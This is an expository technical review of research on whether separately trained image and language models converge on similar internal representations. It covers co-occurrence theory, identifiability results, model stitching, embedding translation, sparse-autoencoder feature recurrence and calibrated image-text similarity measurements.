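None of the three pressures explains the match between the networks. There is only one task, and all the competing solutions compute the same function, so they are equally simple as functions. Weight decay, the standard penalty used to favor simple solutions, destroys the match. So does transforming the labels for one network, or giving each network useful features that the other's data lack. The theorem concerns linear networks with a special kind of label noise, so it is weak evidence about GPT-style models. But it shows that agreement can depend on the training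 algorithm, which is not one of the three pressures.

### Similarity as co-occurrence

The three pressures do not show which representation networks should converge on. To identify it, Huh and colleagues imagine a world that is a sequence of separate events. Each event has exactly one image and one caption, and no two events share an image or a caption.

A *contrastive learner* is a network that learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. It assigns each observation a vector f and scores a pair by the inner product of the two vectors, the same multiply-and-add operation as in the lizard example. Let P(a, b) be the probability that a and b turn up as a nearby pair, and q the share of nearby pairs in training. The odds that a given pair is a nearby one are then qP(a, b) to (1 − q)P(a)P(b). The best possible score is the logarithm of those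 odds, which splits into two parts:

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + log [q / (1 − q)]

The first part is the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of a and b. It is zero if they occur together as often as expected by chance, and positive if they occur together more often. The second part is the same for every pair.

In an invented world with four events, suppose that 64 nearby pairs come out as follows.

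| | Dog in park | Dog on sofa | Tree | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in park | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Dog on sofa | 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Tree | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Lamp | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

Each row adds up to 16, so the count expected by chance is 16 × 16 / 64 = 4 in every cell. With logarithms to base 2, a count of 8 gives a PMI of 1, a count of 4 gives 0 and a count of 2 gives −1. An image learner should therefore place the dog in the park closer to the tree (0) than to the lamp (−1). A text learner that receives the captions "a dog in a park", "a dog on a sofa", "a tree" and "a lamp" has the same counts. Its best table of similarities, or *kernel*, therefore matches the image learner's up to a constant, even though it has never received an image.

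Even in this idealised world, vectors whose inner products equal the PMI values plus a constant do not always exist. They exist in this example because adding 1 to every entry gives a valid table, though the vectors need four dimensions, as many as there are events. Huh and colleagues prove that suitable vectors exist if the world is smooth enough, by a criterion that gets stricter as the number of events grows. They call the condition "somewhat strict" but doubt that convergence needs an exact fit. The result also covers only pairs of events. Two worlds could have identical pair counts but differ in which three events occur together, so the kernel contains much less than the full model of reality in the hypothesis. Many language models also learn by predicting the next word rather than by contrasting pairs.

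### When one caption covers two photographs

The one-to-one assumption matters most. Suppose both dog photographs now have the caption "a dog". That caption covers half of all events, so its row total is 32. It occurs near "a tree" 4 + 2 = 6 times, compared with the 32 × 16 / 64 = 8 expected by chance, so the PMI is log₂(6/8), or −0.42. Its PMI with "a lamp" is the same. "A dog" occurs near itself 20 times, compared with the 16 expected by chance, so the PMI is 0.32.

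| Pair of photographs | PMI from images | PMI from captions |
|---|---|---|
| Dog in park, tree | 0 | −0.42 |
| Dog in park, lamp | −1 | −0.42 |
| Dog in park, dog on sofa | −1 | 0.32 |

No constant can make the two columns match, because the tree and the lamp differ by 1 in the first and are equal in the second. The park dog's nearest neighbour also differs between the learners. It is the tree for the image learner and the other dog for the text learner. Larger models or more data of the same kind would not remove these differences, because both learners are already at their optimum.

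Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof covers only one-to-one observations. For other cases, they suggest that agreement rises to a cap set by how much information the two kinds of input share and by the capacity of each model. To test this, they used the language model LLaMA3-8B-Instruct to condense very detailed photograph captions to various lengths. The longer the caption, the better its representation in language models matched the photograph's representation in image models.

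The result fits the fallback, but caption length may have mattered for other reasons. The researchers averaged each language model's vectors over all the words of a caption, and an average over more words may be steadier. Padding the short captions with uninformative words would help separate the two explanations. No formula gives the cap, so nobody can tell whether the best neighbour score between image and language models, 0.16, is close to it or far below. Researchers would also need to measure how much the many-to-many captions of real data lower the scores.

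### Shared neighbours without shared distances

In the idealised world, the two kernels match completely, distances included. Calibrated measurements support agreement on neighbours much more clearly than agreement on distances, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* leaves the reason as an open question. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an answer. They model a network's vector for an object as

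f = A(Z ⊙ M) + noise

where Z is a list of zeros and ones that records which attributes the object has. M holds the weight that this network gives to each attribute, ⊙ multiplies the two lists position by position, and A assigns each attribute a direction in the embedding space. Only Z is common to all networks.

Two objects are close whenever they share enough attributes, provided that each object has few attributes, the directions are nearly at right angles, and the noise is small. Under these conditions, strong networks should largely agree on which objects are neighbours. Exact distances can differ between networks because they depend on M and A, which vary with architecture and training objective.

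Bangachev and colleagues tested some of the theory's consequences using *sparse autoencoders*, which represent each vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. These sparse representations often agreed across models better than the original vectors did. Common words also had more similar representations than rare ones, as expected if noise shrinks with the number of training examples. The theory explains what form the agreement takes better than why it arises, because it assumes that all models learn the same attributes.

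### Models with the same outputs

Another line of work ignores the world and starts from what models output. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider networks that compute a vector f(x) for the input and a vector g(y) for each possible output, and then assign probabilities by the rule

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / sum over all outputs y′ of exp(f(x) · g(y′))

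Many language models, image classifiers and contrastive learners have this form. In a language model, x is the text so far, and y is the next *token*, a word or piece of a word.

Suppose that a second network, with vectors f′ and g′, gives exactly the same probabilities. Dividing the probability of one output a by that of another output b removes the sum, and taking logarithms leaves

(g(a) − g(b)) · f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b)) · f′(x)

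If the vectors have M numbers, the differences for M such pairs of outputs form the columns of two square matrices, L and L′, and Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) for every input. If both matrices are invertible, f(x) = Af′(x), where A is an invertible matrix that is the same for all inputs. Statisticians call a property *identifiable* when the output probabilities determine it. Here, the probabilities determine the representation up to a linear map. The proof needs at least M + 1 outputs with sufficiently varied vectors. GPT-2 easily meets this requirement, with about 50,000 tokens and vectors of roughly a thousand numbers.

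The map A can stretch the space, so two networks that satisfy the theorem perfectly may still give the same input different neighbours and have a low CKA score. Only measures that are unchanged by any invertible linear map, such as average CCA, are guaranteed to equal 1. The theorem also covers only the last layer of networks with the same set of outputs and vectors of the same length, so it cannot explain agreement between an image classifier and a language model.

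Roeder and colleagues found the expected pattern in experiments. Networks that learned to match patches of small photographs became more linearly similar to each other as training data increased and as hidden layers grew from 64 to 8,192 units. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layers were much more similar across models than three earlier layers. The theorem doesn't strictly cover those four models because their vectors have different numbers of dimensions.

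### When the outputs are only close

Two separately trained models almost never give identical probabilities. The usual measure of the gap is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero for identical predictions and is closely related to the error that language models and classifiers minimise in training. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that a tiny KL divergence does not guarantee similar representations. They build two models that each represent inputs as one cluster per class but arrange the clusters in different orders. They then lengthen the output vectors, which makes both models more certain of the same answers. In their simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 while the average CCA correlation between the representations stayed at about 0.001. The models still disagreed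 about the improbable answers, which KL divergence gives almost no weight.

Two training runs of a real image classifier with two-dimensional vectors also produced different representations. One run placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. Their test errors were almost equal, but the CCA correlation between their representations was only 0.55. Their predicted probabilities were not close (a divergence of about 1.1), so this example shows that equal performance does not guarantee similar representations, but it does not show the same for nearly equal outputs. In a synthetic task, wider networks had closer outputs and more similar representations, which gives some support to the capacity hypothesis.

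A stricter kind of closeness does give a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare *logits*, the raw scores f(x) · g(y) before the model turns them into probabilities, and prove that

average CCA ≥ 1 − D² / (Mμ)

where D² is the average squared difference between the two models' logits, and μ is the variance of the first model's logits along the weakest of the M directions that they occupy. KL divergence can limit D², but only if no output ever has a probability below some τ. Even then, D² may be as large as 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000 and the multiplier at least 23 million, so the guarantee is useless in practice.

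### What the theorems leave open about human concepts

Nielsen and colleagues (2026) found that one network can match another at a task without retaining a human concept that the other represents. They trained a "teacher" network on bird images so that a linear readout of its vectors could recover both the bird's class and an attribute that people would recognise, such as crest colour. They then trained "student" networks to imitate the teacher's class predictions. Students that minimised KL divergence classified the birds better than the teacher did, but a linear readout of their vectors identified the attribute barely more often than guessing among the 33 options. Students that matched the teacher's logits kept much more information about the attribute.

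Identifiability can show that a concept represented in one model is also represented in another, but it does not explain why either model would represent that concept. It also does not apply to people, because they do not use the formula above to assign probabilities to a fixed list of outputs.

The PMI result has a different gap: it treats things as similar when they occur together, which may not match human judgements of similarity. In the invented world, a dog is closer to a tree than to another dog, but most people asked to sort the pictures would presumably put the dogs together. For colours, the two kinds of similarity seem to coincide. Huh and colleagues counted which colours appear within four pixels of each other in small photographs and arranged them by PMI. The layout roughly matched a standard colour space based on human perception, and also the layout of twenty colour words in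 two language models. Co-occurrence may work so well for colours because neighbouring pixels often belong to the same smoothly shaded surface, but it need not work for tools or animals.

The derivation also takes the list of events as given. It assumes we have already decided whether a dog in a park and a dog on a sofa are one event or two, and much of what people mean by a concept depends on that choice. One attempt to fill this gap is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world's structure makes some ways of dividing it up more natural than others.

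## Comparisons between models trained on the same kind of data

Theory does not settle how similar the representations of separately trained networks are in practice. Similarity is easiest to check between networks that take the same kind of input, because researchers can give them identical images or sentences.

### Seventy-eight vision models

Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks as part of their original case for the platonic representation hypothesis. They first measured how many of 19 image classification tasks each network could solve. For each task, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's vectors and counted the task as solved if accuracy reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78. They then grouped the networks by how many tasks they solved and computed the average mutual kNN score within each group, using ten neighbours among 1,000 photographs of places.

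Networks that solved more tasks had representations more similar to one another than weaker networks did. Chance can explain little of this similarity, because unrelated networks score close to zero on the measure used. The strength of the trend depended on the measure. Huh and colleagues had first used CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same modality.

The selection of networks is a bigger problem. Sixty-one of the 78 were ResNets, a common convolutional design, and 49 of those were small networks of one type, each trained on a different image collection. Many of the collections were synthetic. The other 17 networks were vision transformers, most of them presumably trained on large sets of natural photographs. The weak networks may therefore have differed from each other because their training images had little in common. The study shows that broadly capable networks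 resembled each other more than weak ones did, but it does not show that making a network larger causes this, because capability, size and training data all varied together. The training methods also date from about 2020 to 2022, so the result describes networks of that period more than current ones.

### Swapping layers between networks

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) replaced the early layers of AlexNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, with those of three other networks. One was also trained on ImageNet, one on photographs of scenes, and one on a mixture of the two. They joined the two parts with a linear layer fitted on ImageNet pictures. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet test pictures that each combined network misclassified.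 AlexNet alone misclassified 43%.

| AlexNet layers replaced | By ImageNet network | By mixed network | By scene network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| First two | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| First three | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| First four | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| First five | 50% | 52% | 65% |

Without a fitted connector, the error was above 99%. Even the worst combination in the table is far better than that, but the scene network's fifth layer is clearly a poor substitute for AlexNet's.

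Lenc and Vedaldi explain this by saying that the first two layers represent images in a generic way, while later layers specialise in the task. Early layers of image networks typically detect edges at various angles, which are useful for almost any visual task. Later layers can discard whatever the task does not need. For example, a network that only has to recognise kitchens and beaches might drop the details that separate two breeds of dog. A linear connector couldn't restore those details, because it can only rearrange the information that remains.

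Bansal and colleagues tested much more varied pairs. For each of several designs, they trained two copies from different random starting values on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Joining the copies at any layer added at most 3 percentage points of error, and the result was similar when the two copies trained on separate halves of the data. On ImageNet, joining a network trained with labels to networks that had learned their features without labels added at most 5 points.

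CKA was less consistent. For one pair of models on CIFAR-10, one trained with labels and one without, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while stitching never lowered accuracy by more than 3 points. The two results are compatible. Appending a thousand random numbers to every vector would lower CKA, but a connector can be trained to discard them.

Changing the labels gave similar results in the early layers. Bansal and colleagues trained one network only to tell animals from objects, and others on partly or completely random labels. Except in the network trained on completely random labels, the first half of the layers worked about as well inside a standard ten-category network as that network's own layers did. Layers that had learned from 25,000 pictures also raised the accuracy of a network that had learned from 10,000, and layers from a wide network improved a narrow one,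 but not the reverse. The weaker networks could evidently still use the features that the better ones had learned.

A connector that is too powerful could learn the task itself. To check for this, Bansal and colleagues attached an untrained network to a trained one, and the error rose sharply, especially at later layers. A successful match late in the network is therefore stronger evidence of similarity than one near the input, where even random layers preserve much of the input image.

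Successful stitching does not show that two layers do the same job. *Model Stitching* (2023) reports that in small ResNets, a late layer of one network can feed a much earlier layer of another with good accuracy, although the reverse fails. The late layer's output presumably already separates the categories well, so the receiving network only has to pass it along.

### Translating between text-embedding models

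Stitching and similarity scores both require knowing which vectors came from the same input. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that does not need this information. The paper studies text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector for uses such as search. Vec2vec takes one set of vectors from each of two models, with the two sets computed from different texts, and learns to translate between the two spaces.

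Small networks called adapters map each model's vectors into a common space and back out again. Other networks, called discriminators, learn to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to fool them. This makes the whole cloud of translated vectors resemble the target cloud, but individual texts could still land in the wrong places. The training therefore also penalises three kinds of error:

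- a vector changes when it passes into the common space and back to its own space
- a vector changes when it is translated to the other space and back again
- two vectors become more or less similar to each other after translation

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million vectors per model, from Wikipedia passages and search queries, and tested it on new passages in batches of 8,192. A translation counted as correct if the nearest of the target model's own 8,192 vectors belonged to the same passage. For pairs of models built on different pretrained networks, such as GTR (based on T5) and GTE (based on BERT), translations were correct for 82% to 100% of passages, compared with almost none when the vectors were left untranslated.

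The paper also emphasises *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, but the share of correct matches is much better evidence. Translations from a model called Granite to GTE had an average cosine similarity of 0.87, and a simpler matching method that almost never found the right passage still averaged 0.85. GTE's vectors evidently all point in roughly similar directions, so even a wrong answer scores well.

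The translator isn't shown which vectors belong together during training, so its correct matches on new passages must come from structure the two spaces share. The third penalty is based on the assumption that this structure includes the pairwise similarities between vectors. When Jha and colleagues removed this penalty for one pair of models, the translator found almost no correct matches. This result is evidence that the models share more than interchangeable information, but it doesn't show how much of the shared structure comes from overlapping training texts.

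The method has clear limits:

- **Related models.** GTE, E5 and Stella are all based on BERT, and their untranslated vectors already matched for at least 99% of passages. These pairs say little about convergence between independent models.
- **Unfamiliar texts.** On medical records, accuracy between models with different bases fell to between 1% and 60%.
- **Models trained partly on images.** Translations into CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, were correct at most 35% of the time, and translations out of it at most 72%.
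- **Training.** The procedure is unstable, so Jha and colleagues trained several translators for each pair and kept the best. With only 10,000 vectors from one of the models, accuracy was about 1%, compared with 81% for 50,000.

All the models also produce embeddings for similar purposes. Jha and colleagues limit their "strong" version of the platonic hypothesis to networks with the same objective and modality, which makes it narrower than the original in that respect. Their translator is nonlinear, so it doesn't show how simple the relationship between the spaces is. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations instead. If a linear map is enough, the spaces differ by little more than rotation and stretching.

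### Do single features recur?

Two spaces can match overall without having any individual parts in common, so researchers have also looked for matching neurons, which are single positions in a network's lists of numbers. Dravid and colleagues (2023) found "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same patterns in a range of image models. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) compared neurons in GPT-2 language models that differed only in their random starting values. Between 1% and 5% were "universal", which means they consistently responded to the same text in different models.

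The low figure for language models doesn't show that they have little in common. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and each network may mix them differently. Sparse autoencoders, which Bangachev and colleagues used to test their theory, try to undo the mixing. Each is a small additional network that takes a vector h from the larger network and computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

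ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The list z is much longer than h, σ sets most of z's entries to zero, and ĥ is a reconstruction of h from the few that remain. Training reduces the squared difference between h and ĥ. Each entry of z is a *feature*, and the corresponding column of W_dec is its direction in the larger network's space. An autoencoder for GPT-2 might have 16,384 features and use 64 of them at a time. Ideally, each feature would stand for one recognisable thing, such as percentages or adverbs of frequency.

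*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compared sparse autoencoder features across language models. It paired features that were active on the same words, then tested whether the paired features were arranged similarly in the two models' feature spaces. For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. The distances between features matched much less well, with an RSA score of only 0.195.

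These scores come from a favourable selection of feature pairs. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no keyword in common among their top words, and features with more than one partner. About 20% of pairs typically remained. The models compared also split text into the same units and mostly came from the same families. The results show that some features are arranged similarly across language models, but they do not show that most features recur.

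It is also unclear how many features should recur across models, because autoencoders can learn different features even from the same network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same network with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They matched features one to one, by encoder weights and by decoder weights, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoders had 131,000 features. Across nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of features appeared in only one. Many of the unshared features had sensible interpretations, so they weren't all noise.

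Larger autoencoders agreed less than smaller ones. This does not show divergence with scale, because the language model stayed the same while the autoencoder grew. The disagreement comes from the autoencoders used to measure the features, and it will affect any comparison of features across models.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) examined the disagreement more closely by training 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. This is more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder weights and used smaller autoencoders.

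Removing the stable features damaged the rebuilt vectors and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features responded more often to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. Although individual unstable features rarely reappeared in other runs, together they occupied much the same part of the space in every run. Similarly, two people can agree on where a flat sheet lies and still draw different axes on it. In artificial data with a known low-dimensional part, autoencoders recovered that part as a whole but not its individual features.

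As a control, the same test was run on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, so their recurrence depends on what GPT-2 has learned. Automatically written explanations of the random network's features could still score well, so a convincing explanation isn't evidence that a feature is real and repeatable.

Training sparse autoencoders on more data makes their features more consistent between runs, but slowly. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B rebuilt vectors almost as well as a reference version after training on a small fraction of its 500 million tokens. Their features took much longer to match the reference. Only 2% passed a strict similarity test after 5 million tokens, rising to 29% after 50 million. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on up to 10 billion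 tokens and still found about 8% of features unstable. An autoencoder can evidently rebuild vectors well with a set of features that another run would not find.

### The same outputs from different internals

Networks can also produce the same outputs in different ways. Braun and colleagues proved this for linear networks, and *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a nonlinear example using small networks that each draw one picture, such as a skull, by computing the colour at every position. Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues used ordinary gradient-based training to make other networks draw the same pictures.

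The two networks produced nearly identical images but differed internally. In the Picbreeder skull network, changing a single weight could open the mouth or make an eye wink while leaving the rest of the face intact. In the conventionally trained network, such changes mostly distorted the picture in no clearly meaningful way. Kumar and colleagues call the conventional network's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what could be one regularity, such as the symmetry of the face, and entangled because changing one aspect of the picture disturbs others.

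The example is weak evidence about large models, because a network that draws one picture has only one task, and the argument for convergence relies on many tasks. It also does not show that two conventionally trained networks would differ from each other, because it compares networks found in two very different ways.

*Convergence Without Understanding* looks for a similar gap in language models, using 16 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Among 14 of the models, representations were more similar on hard problems than on easy ones. CKA averaged 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. If models converged because they represent reality correctly, they should instead agree most on problems that they solve. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems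 and 0.89 on easy ones, perhaps because there are fewer ways to get a calculation right.

The CKA values are hard to interpret because the hard and easy groups had only about 200 problems each, while language models of this size have vectors with thousands of numbers. By the formula for pure noise, 201 inputs and 2,048 columns would give a CKA of about 0.91. Real vectors are less spread out than noise, so their chance level is probably lower, but the study did not calibrate for it. The overlap of nearest neighbours, which is much less vulnerable to this problem, showed the same pattern, at 0.645 for hard problems and 0.584 for easy ones. The finding that models agree more on hard problems is therefore more credible than the high level of agreement.

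The study also divided each model's layers at the point where a linear classifier could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The paper concludes that the models encode problems similarly but reason about them differently. It infers this from late-layer vectors and does not compare the reasoning steps. Late layers also prepare the next token, so the models' different vocabularies may contribute to the low CKA. Another analysis in the paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is difficult to reconcile with 0.274.

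Another test measured whether the information the models share affects their answers. A classifier trained to predict whether one model would answer correctly was right 66% of the time when applied to the other models. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the models shared little information of this kind. Removing the directions that best predicted correctness changed 1.5% of answers in the main test and 5.5% in a broader one, which shows that those directions have little effect on what the models answer. The test left the rest of the shared structure in place, so it doesn't show whether that structure affects the answers.

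Experiments that transfer vectors between models suggest that some of that structure affects behaviour. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted a linear map, plus a constant shift, between language models of different sizes. They used it to transfer *steering vectors*, which change a model's behaviour when added to its internal vectors, and the transferred versions worked about as well as ones made for the receiving model. Starting the training of a large model's sparse autoencoder from a small model's autoencoder also reduced the computation required by up to half. However, features for meaning and features for text structure differed noticeably in how well they transferred.

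## Comparisons between image models and language models

Two language models given the same sentence have the same information, and they have often trained on overlapping text. Many image models have never received text, and many language models have never received images. If the representations of two such models agree, identical inputs or training examples can't be the reason. The best-known evidence for the platonic representation hypothesis comes from comparing image models with language models, and at least five research groups re-examined it in 2026.

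### A thousand captioned pictures

Huh and colleagues fed 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to an image model and the pictures' captions to a language model. For every pair of layers, they computed mutual kNN by comparing each picture's ten nearest neighbours with those of its caption, and kept the best score.

The image models learned in different ways. Some learned to name objects, and some learned to fill in hidden parts of a picture. DINOv2, a widely used model from Meta, learned from pictures without labels or captions. Only CLIP learned from captions, by matching them to pictures.

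Language models and image models had more similar representations when the language model was better at predicting web text and when the image model was stronger. Language models with representations closer to DINOv2's also did better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. CLIP was more similar to the language models than the other image models were, as one would expect from its training, but the similarity fell after further training to classify ImageNet pictures.

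The best scores, about 0.16, mean that a picture and its caption typically shared 1.6 of their ten neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. It is hard to tell how strong that agreement is without knowing how well two models of the same kind agree. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on Wikipedia pictures and captions from the same collection. The image model DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B scored 0.143, while two image models scored 0.538 and two language models about 0.5. A score of 1 is therefore not a realistic target, but image-language pairs still score little more than a quarter as high as same-modality pairs.

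Better captions close part of the gap. With captions that people wrote specifically to describe the pictures, some pairs of image and language models scored above 0.3. That is higher than the agreement between CLIP's own image and text vectors, even though CLIP was trained to match the two. This can happen because CLIP's training rewards placing a picture near its own caption, but doesn't directly require neighbouring pictures to have neighbouring captions. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a newer model also trained on both modalities, scored higher than any of the separately trained pairs.

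Herbst and colleagues also found that the agreement was strongest in later layers, but never in the last one. About 100 dimensions preserved most of it, although the language models' vectors had between 1,536 and 5,120.

Other evidence doesn't depend on a similarity score. Huh and colleagues cite Merullo and colleagues (2022), who connected an image model to a language model through a single linear layer. The combined model could caption pictures and answer questions about them. Like other stitching results, this shows that one model can use the other's information, but not that the two spaces have the same shape.

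### What calibration changed

The most capable language models in the original experiment were also mostly the largest, and larger models can score higher by chance. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues therefore reran the experiment on 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 image models. They calibrated each score against shuffled captions and checked how strongly each measure still tracked the language models' capability.

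| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | whole spaces | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | whole spaces | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual kNN | near neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues also used a version of CKA that compares how close items are, counting only pairs that are close together. They found no agreement on this measure after calibration. They based the Aristotelian hypothesis on these results together, and describe it as a refinement of the platonic hypothesis. Two spaces that match completely also have the same neighbours, so the platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, but not the reverse.

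The table leaves open whether whole spaces converge, because a correlation of 0.45 is still positive and, more fundamentally, the result depends on how the scores are calibrated. The calibration subtracts the best score that chance would produce across all pairs of layers. Shi and colleagues show that this chance score grows with a model's *effective dimension*, roughly the number of directions its vectors use. If the chance score rises faster with model size than the raw score does, the calibrated score falls. In the LLaMA family, calibration turned a positive trend with size (0.68) into a strongly negative one (−0.85), and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from the language models' vectors alone. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, calibrated CKA trended in the same direction as uncalibrated CKA. Whether whole spaces appear to converge therefore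 depends on the choice of layers, and the case for restricting convergence to neighbours is weaker than the table suggests.

Agreement can also be high when the trend is flat. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to write much more detailed captions for the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures. With these captions, calibrated CKA between DINOv2 and a range of language models was between 0.66 and 0.82, depending on caption length. It was lower with the original captions, which are often little more than a name, such as "Lighthouse on Schiermonnikoog". A comparison that uses the original captions can therefore detect only part of the agreement.

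### A gallery of fifteen million

The *gallery* is the set of items among which a model can find neighbours. In a gallery of only 1,024 pictures, even the nearest neighbour may not be very similar. For the Schiermonnikoog lighthouse, one of the language model's ten nearest captions described a street in Vienna. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the gallery to a million items, the list included a beach, a map and a satellite image of the same Dutch island, and several other lighthouses. These match the caption much better, but a map looks nothing like a lighthouse, so an image model is unlikely to choose it.

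Koepke and colleagues searched for the nearest neighbours of the same 1,024 queries in increasingly large galleries, up to 15 million pictures and captions from the web. As the galleries grew, the agreement between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open language model, dropped from 0.135 to 0.008 for ten neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001 for the single nearest one.

An obvious objection is that agreement by chance also becomes much rarer in a large gallery. For ten neighbours, the comparison with chance looks like this:

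| | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Score expected by chance | 0.0098 | 0.00000067 |
| Ratio of score to chance | about 14 | about 12,000 |
| Largest possible ratio | about 102 | 1.5 million |

(Koepke and colleagues put the ratio at about 800 for 15 million items, but a score of 0.008 gives that ratio for a gallery of one million.)

The score falls to about a seventeenth of its original value, while the ratio to chance rises more than 800-fold. One way to interpret this is to suppose that each model's ten neighbours are drawn at random from the same group of items in the gallery. A score of 0.135 then corresponds to a group of about 74 out of 1,023 items, and a score of 0.008 to a group of 1,250 out of 15 million. On this reading, the models share groupings much more specific than "building" or "animal", but differ in the exact neighbours.

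Neither number is conclusive. A few easy matches can change the ratio a lot. Koepke and colleagues removed duplicate pictures and captions, but in the examples they inspected, most of the matches in the largest galleries were near-duplicates they had missed, such as the same photograph with a slightly different crop. If 8% of the queries had one such match on their lists, the score would be 0.008 even if the models agreed on nothing else.

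The raw score can drop just because the gallery grows. In a larger gallery, the ten nearest items lie closer to the query, so smaller differences between the two spaces are enough to change the list. Shi and colleagues prove a result of this kind and attribute the drop at least partly to this change of scale. The score changes much less if the number of neighbours grows with the gallery. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement stayed fairly stable when they compared the nearest 1%, which is about ten neighbours among 1,024 items but 150,000 among 15 million. The chance level is then 1% for every gallery, so the ratio to chance stays stable too.

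The earlier results compared ten neighbours out of 1,024, or about 1% of the gallery, so the "local" agreement behind the Aristotelian hypothesis is agreement about fairly large neighbourhoods. Similarly, in the gallery of a million items, better language models no longer agreed noticeably more with DINOv2 on the ten nearest neighbours, but they still did on the nearest 1%.

Same-modality comparisons suggest that the collapse at ten neighbours does not happen with every pair of models. For the single nearest neighbour, agreement between OpenLLaMA-3B and OpenLLaMA-13B stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 as the gallery grew, and agreement between two sizes of DINOv2 stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. High agreement is expected within these pairs because the models are closely related, but agreement between DINOv2 and CLIP's image model, which have no training recipe in common, also fell much less than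 agreement between image and language models. Same-modality scores at most halved over the same range of gallery sizes in which the image–language score fell about fiftyfold.

But models of the same modality also receive identical inputs, while a caption leaves out most of what is in a picture. Koepke and colleagues tried to address this by generating captions of about 500 words for a million pictures. Agreement was higher at every gallery size but still fell as the gallery grew. It also fell with larger versions of both models, with language models from other families, and when the researchers chose the best layers separately for each gallery. The drop is therefore robust, but 500 words may still be too few to distinguish a picture from its closest neighbours among a million.

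### The same class but a different picture

Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet to check whether each model finds sensible neighbours on its own. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures for each of 1,000 classes, such as breeds of dog. In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, they used one picture from each class as a query and the other 49 from each class as the gallery to search. DINOv2 compared the pictures, and OpenLLaMA compared captions written by Gemini, which averaged 981 words. DINOv2's nearest neighbour belonged to the right class for 46% of the queries and OpenLLaMA's for 58%, but both models chose the same item only about 11% of the time. The researchers concluded that the two models represent the classes well but organise the items within a class differently.

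The 11% agreement is more impressive than that conclusion suggests. If the models always chose the same class, right or wrong, and then each picked one of its 49 pictures at random, they would agree on the picture 1 time in 49, or 2%. They actually agreed more than five times as often, so they must have had more in common than the classes. Some of the extra agreement may come from near-duplicate photographs, and the very long captions make this a favourable test.

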